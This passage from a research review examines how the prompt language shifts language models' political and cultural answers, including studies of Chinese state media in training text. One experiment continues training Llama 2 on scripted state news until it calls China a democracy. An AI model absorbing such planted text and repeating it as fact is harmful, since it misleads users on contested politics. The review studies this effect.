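Answers can also move towards the opinions of a language's speakers and still be closer to American opinion. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, asked three OpenAI models and three of Google's Gemma models to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic. The prompts named no country. They compared the share of imagined people in favour with real surveys. Five of the six models matched American opinion better than local opinion in Dutch, three did in Danish, and none did in Portuguese.

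Models matched local opinion poorly even in Danish and Dutch, where most speakers live in one or two countries and the language therefore clearly indicates a population. The highest correlation between a model and a population was only about 0.4. National opinions are similar, with most correlations between the countries in the study falling between 0.7 and 0.95, so telling one country from another requires consistent answers, and the models' answers were inconsistent. A model's consistency when asked again predicted its match with local opinion better than its skill in the language did. Some of the poor match is therefore noise, although noise alone would not make the answers favour American opinion.

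Developing a model in China doesn't seem to be enough to make it express Chinese values. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared Chinese and American models with Chinese and American respondents on two sets of moral questions. The study combined two questionnaire languages with three identities for the model: a Chinese citizen, an American citizen or no stated nationality. Powdthavee reports that in Mandarin, even the Chinese models were closer to Western respondents than to Chinese ones, and that neither the language nor a Chinese identity reduced this much.

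*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) reports a similar result for models given identities defined by country, age, sex and education. The study tested one model each from the United States, Poland and China, and none had its best match with respondents from its home country. The Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, had its worst match with Chinese respondents.

Models match human opinion poorly even in languages with plenty of training text. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) compared 19 models with 40 million human decisions about whom to save in an unavoidable accident. Across more than 100 languages, most models did not match human preferences closely, but they did about as well in languages with little training text as in those with a lot. Factual accuracy, by contrast, is usually much lower in languages with little training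 text.

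## Do the answers follow the views of the people who write in each language?

If a model learns its opinions from separate communities of writers, its answers should differ most on topics where those communities disagree, and each answer should lean towards the side that writes in that language. Questions about disputed territories, wars and governments test this better than survey questions about work or family, which people disagree about within every country. The opposing sides in these disputes often publish in different languages, so a researcher can predict which way an answer should lean.

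### Disputed territories

BorderLines, an early test of this kind, covers 251 territories that two or more countries claim. Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (*This Land is {Your, My} Land*, 2023) took the territories from a Wikipedia list and wrote a question about each one, such as whether Ceuta belongs to Spain or Morocco. They machine-translated the questions into the claimants' languages, which gave 726 questions in 49 languages.

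A single country controls 161 of these territories. Let *C* be how often a model names that country when asked in the country's own language, and *N* how often it does so when asked in the rival claimants' languages. The measure of bias is

$$\text{bias} = 100 \times \frac{C - N}{N}$$

A model scores 0 if its answers don't depend on the language. The table shows GPT-4's results under three sets of instructions. The instructions were always in English, and only the language of the question varied.

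| Instruction | Names the controlling country in its own language | Names it in a rival's language | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the most likely country | 76.9% | 63.2% | 21.6 |
| Answer as a UN peacekeeper | 74.6% | 67.7% | 10.2 |
| Answer as a citizen of the country whose language it is | 80.6% | 60.3% | 33.8 |

Under the plain instruction, GPT-4 assigned Crimea to Russia when asked in Russian and to Ukraine when asked in Ukrainian. Both answers mentioned the other side, with the Russian one noting that other countries recognise Crimea as Ukrainian. On other famous disputes, GPT-4's answer did not change with the language. It assigned the Golan Heights to Israel in both Hebrew and Arabic, and Taiwan to the government in Taipei in both the simplified characters used in mainland China and the traditional characters used in Taiwan.

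The Crimean answers were also easy to reverse. When GPT-4 was told to consider each country's main religion and language first, it chose Ukraine when asked in Russian and Russia when asked in Ukrainian. A firm viewpoint learned from Russian text should be harder to reverse.

The overall bias could also simply reflect how often text in each language mentions each country. Arabic text probably mentions Morocco more often than Spanish text does, so a model that had never read an argument about Ceuta might still be more likely to answer "Morocco" in Arabic. This could also explain the results of the tests that asked which country a city or artist belongs to.

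A model can't use this shortcut for death tolls, because the answer is a number rather than the name of a country. A death toll also has a true value, unlike the ownership of Crimea. In *How User Language Affects Conflict Fatality Estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) compared answers to questions about conflict deaths asked in Arabic and Hebrew, and in Turkish and Kurdish. But comparing the languages of two opponents doesn't show what the model tells people who ask in other languages.

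### The war in Ukraine in 112 languages

Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, tested 112 languages, most of them spoken far from the war in Ukraine. The test covers ten topics, each with one statement that favours Russia and one that favours Ukraine. For example, one statement attributes the 2022 invasion to Russian security concerns, and the other attributes it to a Russian ambition to dominate Ukraine. GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each scored their agreement with all twenty statements ten times per language, which produced 67,200 scores.

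If *ȳ*_R is the average agreement with the pro-Russian statements and *ȳ*_U the average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones, the balance is

$$B = \bar{y}_R - \bar{y}_U$$

The balance runs from −100, for complete agreement with the Ukrainian side, to 100, for complete agreement with the Russian side. A model that averages 20 on the Russian statements and 80 on the Ukrainian ones has a balance of −60. If a model tends to agree with everything in a particular language, that tendency raises both averages and largely cancels out.

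| Prompt language | Balance |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.5 |
| Swedish | −53.9 |
| Russian | −45.0 |
| Mandarin Chinese | −42.7 |
| Sango (Central African Republic) | −27.3 |

The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, including Russian, but the strength of the lean varied by language. The gap between Ukrainian and Russian was 25.5 points.

Chupilkin compared these balances with political opinion by giving each country the average balance of its official languages. Countries whose balances leaned more towards Russia tended to have more people with a favourable view of Russia, to give Ukraine less aid and to support it less often at the United Nations.

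| Compared with | Countries | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people with a favourable view of Russia, 2024 | 35 | 0.57 |
| Lack of support for Ukraine in six UN votes | 183 | 0.38 |
| Aid to Ukraine relative to the size of the economy | 41 | −0.71 |

The balance accounts for about a third of the variation between countries in public opinion, 15% in UN votes and half in aid (the squares of these correlations). All three models showed the same three relationships. Many countries share an official language, so they aren't independent evidence, but the correlations became slightly stronger when Chupilkin merged countries with identical sets of languages.

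The published margins of error are too narrow to support a conclusion about countries in general, because they account for the choice of topics and variation in the models' answers but treat the set of countries as fixed. For public opinion, the published interval is 0.44 to 0.62. Treating the 35 countries as a sample gives a conventional interval of about 0.29 to 0.76.

The Russian balance is only three points more favourable to Russia than the average country's, and the Mandarin balance is more favourable still, although a simple version of the theory would put Russian at the extreme. The Ukrainian balance is 23 points less favourable than the average. One possible reason Russian is so close to the average is that people write it in many countries, including Ukraine, and that exiles and opponents of the war also write in it.

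Poor understanding may partly explain the results at the other end of the scale. A model that hardly understands Sango might score every statement near the middle, which would bring the balance close to zero. Since every language leans towards Ukraine, a balance close to zero counts here as relatively pro-Russian. Countries whose languages have little text online could then look sympathetic to Russia regardless of what anyone there thinks of the war. If those countries also tended to abstain at the UN, a correlation would follow. Poor understanding explains the result for aid less convincingly, because most donors are wealthy countries whose languages the models handle well.

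A program also translated the statements and checked the translations, so a word for "justified" that is stronger in one language than in another could change a score. Chupilkin presents the spread of wartime messages into training data as one possible explanation but did not examine any training text. Testing that explanation requires finding such messages in the data and measuring their effect on a model.

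### Chinese state media in training data

Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State media control influences large language models* (2026), attempted both steps for China in six studies. In the first two, they looked for government-directed text in training data. In the third, they added such text to a model's training data, and in the last three, they looked for its expected effects in commercial models.

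They began with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One contains about 530,000 newspaper articles that they had previously identified as following scripts from the central government. The other contains about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of Xi Jinping, China's leader. They compared both with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open collection of training text built from Common Crawl.

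To find copied passages, they counted the five-word sequences in each document and measured the overlap with cosine similarity. If *a* and *b* are the lists of counts for two documents, this is

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

They treated a similarity of 0.2 or more as a match, so two articles that each contain 400 different five-word sequences would need to share 80 of them. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs just above this threshold and judged that 86% and 95% of them involved copying, either from each other or from a common source.

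By this measure, 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese text, matched state-coordinated media. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so removing official websites from the training data would leave most of this text in place.

When Waight and colleagues searched for copied text from state media and Wikipedia in the same way, they found 12 times as many matches for state media as for Wikipedia. The 1.64% is 41 times the share of documents that come from Chinese Wikipedia's own site, but that ratio exaggerates the difference because it includes copies of state media anywhere on the web and Wikipedia text only at its source.

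Companies don't publish the training data for their commercial models, so the second study tested what the models had memorised. Waight and colleagues selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and about as many typical of other Chinese web text. They gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of each phrase. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state-media phrases nearly word for word, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases.

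A model can also complete a phrase it hasn't memorised if only one ending is likely. But in CulturaX, the state phrases had more possible endings than the ordinary ones, so they should have been harder to guess. The result is good evidence that this text was in the models' training data, though a model can memorise a slogan without its answers reflecting the opinion behind it.

### What happens when a model reads more of it

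The third study is an experiment. Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters that had seen very little Chinese, in three separate versions:

- One version read scripted news.
- Another read other news from state-controlled media, matched with the scripted articles by broad topic, year and length.
- The last read ordinary Chinese web text of similar length, after the removal of documents that overlapped with state-coordinated media.

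Each version then received the same short post-training, mostly in English. At ten points along the way, GPT-4o compared each version's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a Llama 2 model that had received only the post-training. GPT-4o chose the answer more favourable to China, so choosing a version's answers 50% of the time would mean no change.

After training on only 6,400 examples of scripted news, the new model gave the more favourable answer in Chinese almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but by less. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on web text both said that it was. The version trained on ordinary state-controlled news denied it and described the system as a hybrid, while the one trained on scripted news called China a democracy.

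The versions differed only in the text they were given, so the added text caused the changes. The two kinds of news had different effects, which suggests that the scripting itself matters, and not just exposure to Chinese text about the same events. However, the articles were matched by very broad topic categories, so the two sets may still have covered different stories.

The effect of ordinary web text matters for the idea that a model's answers follow the views of the people who write in each language. People who write in Chinese may view China more favourably than people who write in English, whether or not they are following a script. Censorship may also have removed criticism of China from the web before anyone collected the text. Either would affect a model trained on that text, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

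The scripted news also affected answers in other languages. After simplified Chinese, the effect was strongest in traditional Chinese, then Japanese, then Korean, and weaker in Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese. Traditional Chinese, Japanese and Korean rank in the same order by how many tokens they share with simplified Chinese. Qi and colleagues found that sharing tokens also predicted how consistent models were about facts across languages.

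The Japanese result fits poorly with the idea that a model learns a separate set of views for each language community. Japanese writers don't generally repeat the Chinese government's messages about itself, so a model that had learned their views should have been hard to influence this way. In Llama 2, the new associations seem to have spread to Japanese through the written characters it shares with Chinese. A larger model trained on plenty of Japanese text might be less affected, but the experiment can't show that.

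Repeating the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1, at 8 billion parameters, gave similar results. But the experiment differs from commercial training in ways that probably exaggerate the effect. The added text came near the end of training, and text that comes later in training tends to influence models more. The added text was also all scripted news, which makes up only a small part of the Chinese documents in CulturaX. The effect became smaller when Waight and colleagues translated the post-training examples into Chinese, and commercial assistants receive far more post-training than these models did.

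A direct test would require two large models identical except for the state media in their training data. Waight and colleagues consider it too expensive to train many such models from scratch, so they checked whether commercial models give more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English, as the experiment predicts.

### The same questions in Chinese and English

In the fourth study, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 political questions in Chinese and English, such as whether a particular leader was a dictator. They translated each answer into the other language so that nine research assistants could compare each pair of answers in a single language. The assistants chose the more favourable answer in each pair without knowing which prompt had produced which answer.

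For 70 questions about China, the assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. For 191 questions about other countries, they chose it 52.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. This is evidence against the idea that GPT-3.5 is simply more positive about everything in Chinese. However, the 52.8% is an average, and the assistants clearly preferred the Chinese answer for some questions and the English answer for others.

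In a larger test, Waight and colleagues put 828 questions about six countries to four OpenAI and Anthropic models, and used two of those models to judge which answers were more favourable. Chinese prompts produced the more favourable answer about China in 69% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model. For several models, they also produced more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea. There was no clear preference on questions about the United States and the United Kingdom.

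This is consistent with the influence of text that favors some governments over others. It does not show that the text was scripted, because a Chinese citizen writing an unprompted forum post might have the same sympathies.

The fifth study used questions that real people had asked, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Chinese Communist Party. Of these, 822 came from WildChat, a public record of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese. Waight and colleagues estimate that 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in WildChat began with a request related to Chinese politics. In their sample of such requests, about 30% were for information or an opinion, and nearly half were for a piece of writing, such as a school essay.

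Most of these models were out of date by the time the paper appeared, so the team repeated the main tests and published the results on a companion website. The site's *Model Audit* covers nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. All nine gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, showed the smallest difference. Judges preferred its Chinese answers only 59% of the time, because its English answers were already strongly favourable to China. The site's *Cross-Model Audit*, which compares models in the same language to reveal such cases, ranked V4 Pro as the most favourable to China in both languages. A small gap between languages can therefore mean that a model takes the same side in both, much as it can give the same wrong answer to a factual question.

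The new results aren't strictly comparable with the old ones. In the original study, the judge compared refusals with proper answers and usually chose the answers. The replication left out any question that a model refused in either language, which removed more than a fifth of the questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The site's *Memorization Evidence* reports that the newer models completed memorised phrases more often, but they received clearer instructions and could write longer completions.

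### Press freedom in 37 countries

China's system of media control is unusually well organised, so Waight and colleagues looked for the same pattern elsewhere in their sixth study. They chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language, such as Denmark, Poland, Vietnam and Turkmenistan. This rule excludes English, Arabic and Spanish. Each country's media probably supply much of the text about its politics in its national language.

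They put about 134 questions per country to four models, in the national language and in English, and had a model judge which answer reflected better on the country. They compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' press freedom index. In countries with less press freedom, the models' answers in the national language were more favourable relative to those in English. In the countries with the most press freedom, the answers differed little between languages or were slightly more critical in the national language.

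Waight and colleagues tested whether poor language skills explain this pattern, since a model that struggles in Turkmen or Tajik might fall back on bland, positive answers about any country. They asked about the United States and China in the same languages. Answers about the United States did not follow the pattern. Answers about China were somewhat more favourable in the languages of countries with less press freedom, but in general the relationship was specific to questions about the speakers' own country.

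Another problem is that outsiders write most of the English text about a country. Foreign journalists and human rights groups write critically about Turkmenistan but seldom about Denmark. The gap between English and the local language would then be larger for Turkmenistan even if its own writers were no more positive about their country than Danish writers are about theirs. Waight and colleagues found much the same pattern when they replaced English with Spanish or Chinese, with one exception for Claude Sonnet. But writers in those languages are outsiders too, so this result doesn't rule out the explanation.

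The judge's question was also about the country as a whole. Roughly half of the prompts about named leaders concerned members of the opposition. A favourable answer may therefore express affection for the country more than support for its government.

The replication, *Cross-National Audit*, again found more favourable answers in the national languages of countries with less press freedom. In an article for a general audience, Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers acknowledge that none of their studies could prove the claim alone. The case depends on how well four findings fit together: state-coordinated text is in an open collection, commercial models can reproduce it, a small model changes its answers after being trained on it, and commercial models' answers differ between languages in the direction the first three findings would predict.

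That evidence strongly supports the general idea that the text in each language affects a model's answers in that language. The evidence that state control in particular causes the gap in commercial models is weaker, because ordinary Chinese web text moved Llama 2 in the same direction, and nobody has measured how much each source contributes to the training of GPT-5.5 or Claude.

The studies of China also make it harder to say whose views the text in a language represents. A model learns from the text that remains online, and a government can shape that text by adding scripted material and censoring other material. The model's answers in Chinese may therefore reflect the views of the people who control publication more than those of the population.

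This may help explain why answers about politics seem to follow a language's text, while Wedgwood and colleagues found that answers about personal values mostly don't follow its speakers' views. No institution issues a script about whether adult children should care for a frail parent, for example. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a great deal of text, repeats the same wording, and publishes in a language that has little other training text and belongs mainly to one country. They report signs of this in a smaller study of official vaccine schedules.

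### Taiwan and the opposite result

One test found that a Chinese model leaned further towards the Chinese government's position in English than in Chinese. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan in both languages. An answer passed if it acknowledged Taiwan's self-government and contained no refusal or phrases associated with Chinese government claims. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, scored the answers, so the score measures agreement with one side of a dispute.

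| Model | Passed in Chinese | Passed in English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10 | 8 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 0 |

If DeepSeek Chat had simply absorbed the views in its Chinese training text, one might expect it to do worse in Chinese. Ko suggests that its developers may have tuned the English answers for a foreign audience, but acknowledges that this is speculation.

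The result is too weak to support that conclusion. DeepSeek Chat's advantage in Chinese comes from four questions, and it is the only difference for an individual model that Ko reports as statistically significant (*p* = 0.046). The test behind that figure is unreliable for such small numbers, and an exact version gives *p* = 0.125. Of the other five Chinese models, two did better in Chinese by one question each, one did worse by one question, and two failed every question in both languages.

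The choice of characters matters more, because Ko wrote the Chinese questions only in the traditional characters used in Taiwan, where most writers would reject the Chinese government's claim. A model that followed the people who write in that script should do better in it than in simplified Chinese, and perhaps better than in English. So DeepSeek's result might even support the idea of training communities. Ko lists the lack of a comparison with simplified characters as a limitation. In BorderLines, GPT-4 gave the same answer about Taiwan in both scripts under the plain instruction, but different answers when told to answer as a citizen.

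Several American models did slightly worse in Chinese, as expected from Waight and colleagues' findings, but only by one or two questions each. On this subject, the choice of model can matter far more than the choice of language. GPT-5.2 passed every question in both languages, and DeepSeek R1 passed none. Waight and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they compared DeepSeek R1 with GPT-4o in the same language. R1 gave the more favourable answer about China for 99% of their questions.

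### A speaker or a change of tone

Even if the text in each language causes the differences, the model may not have learned a distinct speaker for each language. If Chinese text usually mentions the Communist Party alongside words of praise, for example, a model could simply learn to put those words together without representing who wrote them. Its answers would then sound like a supporter's, but only on that topic.

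The pattern across countries is evidence against the simplest explanation, that answers in Chinese are warmer about everything. The pattern could still come from separate associations for each country, warm for China and Russia and neutral for Britain. These studies measure only how favourable an answer is, so they can't distinguish such associations from a point of view.

The results on the war in Ukraine are similarly ambiguous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has learned two kinds of writer, a pro-Ukrainian one with a balance of −80 and another with a balance of 60. If the pro-Ukrainian writer is 93% likely in Ukrainian and 75% likely in Russian, the average balances are about −70 and −45, as Chupilkin measured. But a single assistant would produce the same averages if the associations of Russian words slightly weakened its opinion.

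Evidence for a speaker would have to show that opinions occur together in consistent sets, as they did in Andreas's toy encyclopedia. A suitable test would collect many Russian answers to the same questions and check whether acceptance of one pro-Russian claim goes with acceptance of the others. Chupilkin reports that leaving out any one topic hardly changed the ranking of countries. This is much weaker evidence because nine of the ten topics remain each time, and the result concerns averages across countries rather than the coherence of individual answers.

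## Does the language act as a signal about who is asking?

Asking a question in Korean can change a model's answer in at least two ways. The model may reproduce what it learned from Korean text, which is retrieval. Or it may treat the Korean as evidence that the user comes from Korea and choose an answer to suit that user, which is tailoring. A single assistant with one set of opinions could tailor its answers, so tailoring does not require a separate speaker for each language.

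If someone asks in Korean what young children usually eat as a snack, a model may name a Korean snack, which is probably what the user wants. It may do this because it infers from the language where the user is from, or because it draws on different text in each language. Stating the user's nationality helps to tell these explanations apart. If the model was only inferring where the user is from, the language should stop affecting the answer. If it draws on different text in each language, the effect should remain, but it may also remain because the model doesn't use the stated nationality.

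Models respond to hints about a user. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) compared conversations containing demographic cues with matched neutral ones in five models. An internal signal correlated with how much the cues changed the models' recommendations (up to 0.87). Removing the signal often suppressed the change more effectively than telling the model to ignore demographics. This makes it plausible that models also tailor answers based on the user's language, but doesn't show that they do.

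### One identity, eight languages

Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026), in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, examined what happens when the identity stays fixed. In their example, the prompt describes the user as British, and the model answers a question about literature with Shakespeare in English and Cervantes in Spanish. If *M*(*u*, *x*, *l*) is the model's answer to user *u*, who asks question *x* in language *l*, the model is inconsistent when two languages exist for which

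$$M(u,x,l_1) \neq M(u,x,l_2)$$

in meaning, and not just in wording. Resck and colleagues call this cross-lingual cultural inconsistency and regard it as a failure to follow instructions, since the prompt has already identified the user. When the prompt gives no identity, they accept that adapting to the language is often appropriate.

Their questions come from BLEnD, a collection about everyday life in different countries. They removed the country names, so "What is the most popular sport in Mexico?" became "What is the most popular sport?" The answer options came from different countries. The test had 391 multiple-choice items based on 79 questions, in eight languages.

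To measure consistency, they adapted Fleiss' kappa:

$$\kappa_S = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here *P*ₒ is the share of language pairs that produce the same answer, and *P*ₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often the model chooses each option. An invalid answer counts as disagreeing with every other answer, so a model can't raise its score by failing to answer. Suppose a model chooses A in five languages and B in three. Of the 28 language pairs, 13 agree, or 46%. If that were the average over all items and chance agreement were 25%, the score would be 0.29.

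| Model | All eight languages, no identity | All eight languages, identity stated | English, Chinese and Spanish, no identity | Other five languages, no identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.309 | 0.324 | 0.461 | 0.271 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.409 | 0.424 | 0.469 | 0.392 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.581 | 0.618 | 0.625 | 0.565 |

Stating an identity raised the scores by less than 0.04, averaged over eight nationalities. If guesses about the user's nationality had caused most of the disagreement, the improvement should have been much larger.

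However, the instruction was "You are a person from Mexico", which gives the identity to the model and not to the user. The models also followed it poorly, choosing the answer associated with the stated country between 42% and 58% of the time, so the results can't rule out tailoring.

Consistency was lowest among Indonesian, Persian, Korean, Arabic and Greek, the five languages with less text on the web. On 1,056 questions that Resck and colleagues selected for training Qwen, the model's Greek answer was invalid or differed from the most common answer 502 times. This happened 411 times in Persian and about 280 times each in English, Chinese and Spanish.

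Tailoring answers to the user's likely country could produce this pattern, because Greek identifies a country much more clearly than Spanish or English does, but poor comprehension or translation could also produce it. Resck and colleagues treat the link with the amount of text as only an association, since eight languages are too few to separate it from differences in script, region and translation quality.

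They also used the logit lens to read off an answer at each layer. In Llama, answers associated with the prompt language's country became much more common at around layers 22 to 25 of 32, where the answers in different languages also came to agree more. For seven of the eight countries, the increase was steepest in the country's own language. The exception was Algeria, whose answers increased most in English.

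Resck and colleagues interpret this as the model adapting to the culture it associates with the prompt language. The effect was modest. In Llama, a country's answers gained about 4.4 percentage points more from the first layer to the last when the prompt was in that country's language than when it was in other languages. The difference was about 3.2 points in Gemma and 1.9 in Qwen. The prompts in this analysis stated no identity, and the researchers didn't alter the layers to see whether the answers changed. A model that simply recalled Indonesian text when asked in Indonesian could produce the same pattern without representing the user.

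### Stating a country

A clearer test varies the language and the stated country separately. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave three models ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or leave ageing parents to work abroad. The prompts were in English or a language of the user's country, with or without a sentence such as "I am from India." Two AI judges scored the advice from 1 (most group-oriented) to 5 (most individualist).

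The table gives the effects of language alone and country alone as Cohen's *d*, the difference from the plain English prompt divided by the standard deviation. The last two columns show the added effect of changing the language when the prompt already stated the country. Negative numbers mean more group-oriented advice.

| Model | Language alone (*d*) | Country alone (*d*) | Language added to country (points) | *p* |
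|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.14 | 0.017 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.32 | −0.61 | +0.09 | 0.097 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.75 | −1.21 | +0.14 | 0.034 |

One would expect this pattern from tailoring. Language alone moved the advice in the same direction as the country did, but by less. Once the model was given the country, the language made little further difference, and the direction of that difference varied by model.

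The evidence is weak, though. The judges' scores correlated at only 0.575. With three models, a standard correction for multiple tests would require a *p*-value below 0.0167, and none of the three language effects meets that threshold. The first two effects also come from comparing advice for many countries with a single set of ten English answers.

Tailored advice isn't necessarily closer to what people in the user's country believe. Survey answers from Japan were the most individualist of the ten countries, but the models gave Japanese users more group-oriented advice than those answers would suggest. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to outdated stereotypes in the training text. But answers to survey questions about divorce, religion and authority are only a rough guide to the advice Japanese people would want.

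Wedgwood and colleagues tested the effect of stating a country on a larger scale. Besides the language-only and prediction prompts described earlier, they used one prompt that said the user was from a country and another that told the model to answer as if it were from that country. The table uses their measures of how far answers moved from the model's English answer and how much closer they came to survey respondents' answers.

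| Model | Shift, language alone | Shift, user's country added | Movement towards respondents, user's country added | Movement, model answers as if from the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.137 | 0.166 | 0.007 | 0.031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.105 | 0.150 | 0.018 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.128 | 0.168 | 0.038 | 0.059 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.128 | 0.169 | −0.007 | 0.020 |

Adding "I am from Egypt" to an Arabic question therefore changed the answers only a little more than the Arabic did alone.

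The experiment doesn't show how changing the language affects predictions for a given country, because it named each country only in a language used for the survey there. No prompt said "I am from Egypt" in English, for example. The English prompts show that naming a country can matter even when the language stays the same. Predictions for Kenya were among those that moved most towards the survey answers, while GPT-5.4's predictions gained only 0.025 for the United States and 0.010 for Great Britain.

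*Made-in China, Thinking in America* compared model answers with those of Chinese and American respondents, varying both the language of the questions and the model's stated identity. Asking in Chinese and telling the model that it was from China each made the answers less similar to those of Americans, and both effects were statistically significant. The language therefore had some effect beyond that of the stated identity.

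Giving a model both a country and its language still doesn't reproduce the full differences between populations. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) repeated a prediction task in local languages for 16 societies. Every model still predicted less variation between societies than the survey had measured.

If a Korean prompt affected the model only by making it think of a Korean speaker, describing such a speaker in English should have the same effect. Won and Hu (2026) tested this in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, using 600 requests for advice, eight models and 12 languages other than English. In one condition, the model answered a translated question in the target language. In the other, it answered the English question in English as a "native speaker" of that language.

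One request was about a boyfriend who always responds to criticism by saying "I didn't mean to". In Korean, GPT-5.5 suggested telling him that the feedback was meant to improve the relationship. When it answered in English as a Korean speaker, it warned that "we're not solving anything" if he made everything about his intentions.

Across the study, the native-speaker instruction produced warmer wording but less concrete advice. When the models had to choose a course of action, it also made them favour confrontation over less direct approaches such as mediation or compromise.

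The differences don't measure retrieval alone. Telling a model to act as a native speaker may lead it to exaggerate, and the translated questions may have differed slightly from the originals. Translating the answers back into English could also have affected their tone, though not which actions the models chose. Won and Hu did not compare the advice with that of real speakers, so their results don't show which method produces more authentically Korean advice.

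### When two documents disagree

When a model is given documents along with a question, as a search tool might do, it can also rely more on those written in the language of the question. This tendency is called query-language preference. *Where's Waldo?* (Ki, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces WALDO, a test built to isolate it.

The researchers looked for facts that editors had added to French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali Wikipedia but were missing from the corresponding English article. For instance, the Chinese article on the football manager Ruud van Nistelrooy reported that he took temporary charge of Manchester United in October 2024. The model received both articles, in random order, and a question in either Chinese or English.

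In one version of the test, the English article lacked the fact. In the other, Ki and colleagues used a language model to insert a conflicting one, such as September 2024. The documents stayed the same when the language of the question changed. The table shows how often the models cited the article in the other language (Chinese, in this example) as their source.

| Model | Fact missing from English, asked in the other language | Fact missing from English, asked in English | Articles conflict, asked in the other language | Articles conflict, asked in English |
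|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.6% | 97.7% | 89.9% | 19.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 97.3% | 94.5% | 80.2% | 27.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97.2% | 94.2% | 77.4% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.3% | 89.9% | 62.3% | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.6% | 59.0% | 65.6% | 14.4% |

When only one article contained the fact, the stronger models used it whatever the language of the question. The three small open models did this less reliably, giving the right answer 12 to 18 percentage points less often when asked in English. When the articles conflicted, all eight models tended to follow the one written in the language of the question. On average, they gave the original fact 56 percentage points more often when asked in the language of the article that contained it.

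Stored knowledge can't explain this, because Ki and colleagues tested each model only on facts dated after its reported training cutoff, and only on questions it got wrong in both languages without the articles. Asking in Chinese therefore shouldn't have helped the model recall the answer from Chinese training text.

They also swapped the two versions, putting the original fact in the English article and the altered one in the other-language article. The preference reversed, with GPT-5.5 giving the original fact 76.5% of the time when asked in English and 20.4% when asked in the other language. If a model had already learned the original fact, it should have preferred that fact wherever it appeared.

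Other explanations also had little support. When both articles contained the same fact, the gap almost disappeared for most models. In the three small open models, neither the order of the articles nor whether the topic was local to the other language explained the preference, and differences in length had no consistent effect. In a smaller test with 100 questions, Ki and colleagues added four web pages, two in each language, and the models still followed the language of the question when the Wikipedia articles conflicted.

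The result is strong evidence that language affects the choice between sources, but it doesn't show why. A model might infer that a Chinese speaker would trust or want to read a Chinese source, which would be a kind of tailoring. It might also simply match a question more easily with text in the same language. Telling the model that a Chinese user is asking in English could help separate these explanations.

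The inserted conflicts were also artificial, and the articles gave the model little reason to trust one version over the other. Ki and colleagues argue that a model should then point out the disagreement, whatever the language of the question. This matters for disputed claims because, if a search returned both the Russian and Ukrainian accounts, even a model with no national bias in its training could repeat the Russian one in Russian and the Ukrainian one in Ukrainian.

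### People also answer differently

People's answers can depend on language or cultural cues too. In 2000, Ying-yi Hong and colleagues reported that students in Hong Kong who were familiar with both Chinese and American culture explained behaviour differently depending on which culture's symbols they were shown. The cues were pictures, but a language might have a similar effect. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) tested this idea in language models by comparing Chinese and English prompts. It found some small differences in the same direction as those between human cultures, but not the expected change in what it calls the "system of thought".

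There is direct evidence that language affects people's answers to moral dilemmas. Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014), in *Your Morals Depend on Language*, asked people whether they would push a man off a footbridge to stop a train from killing five others. In their main experiment, with 725 participants, 18% said they would when they read the dilemma in their native language, compared with 44% in a foreign one.

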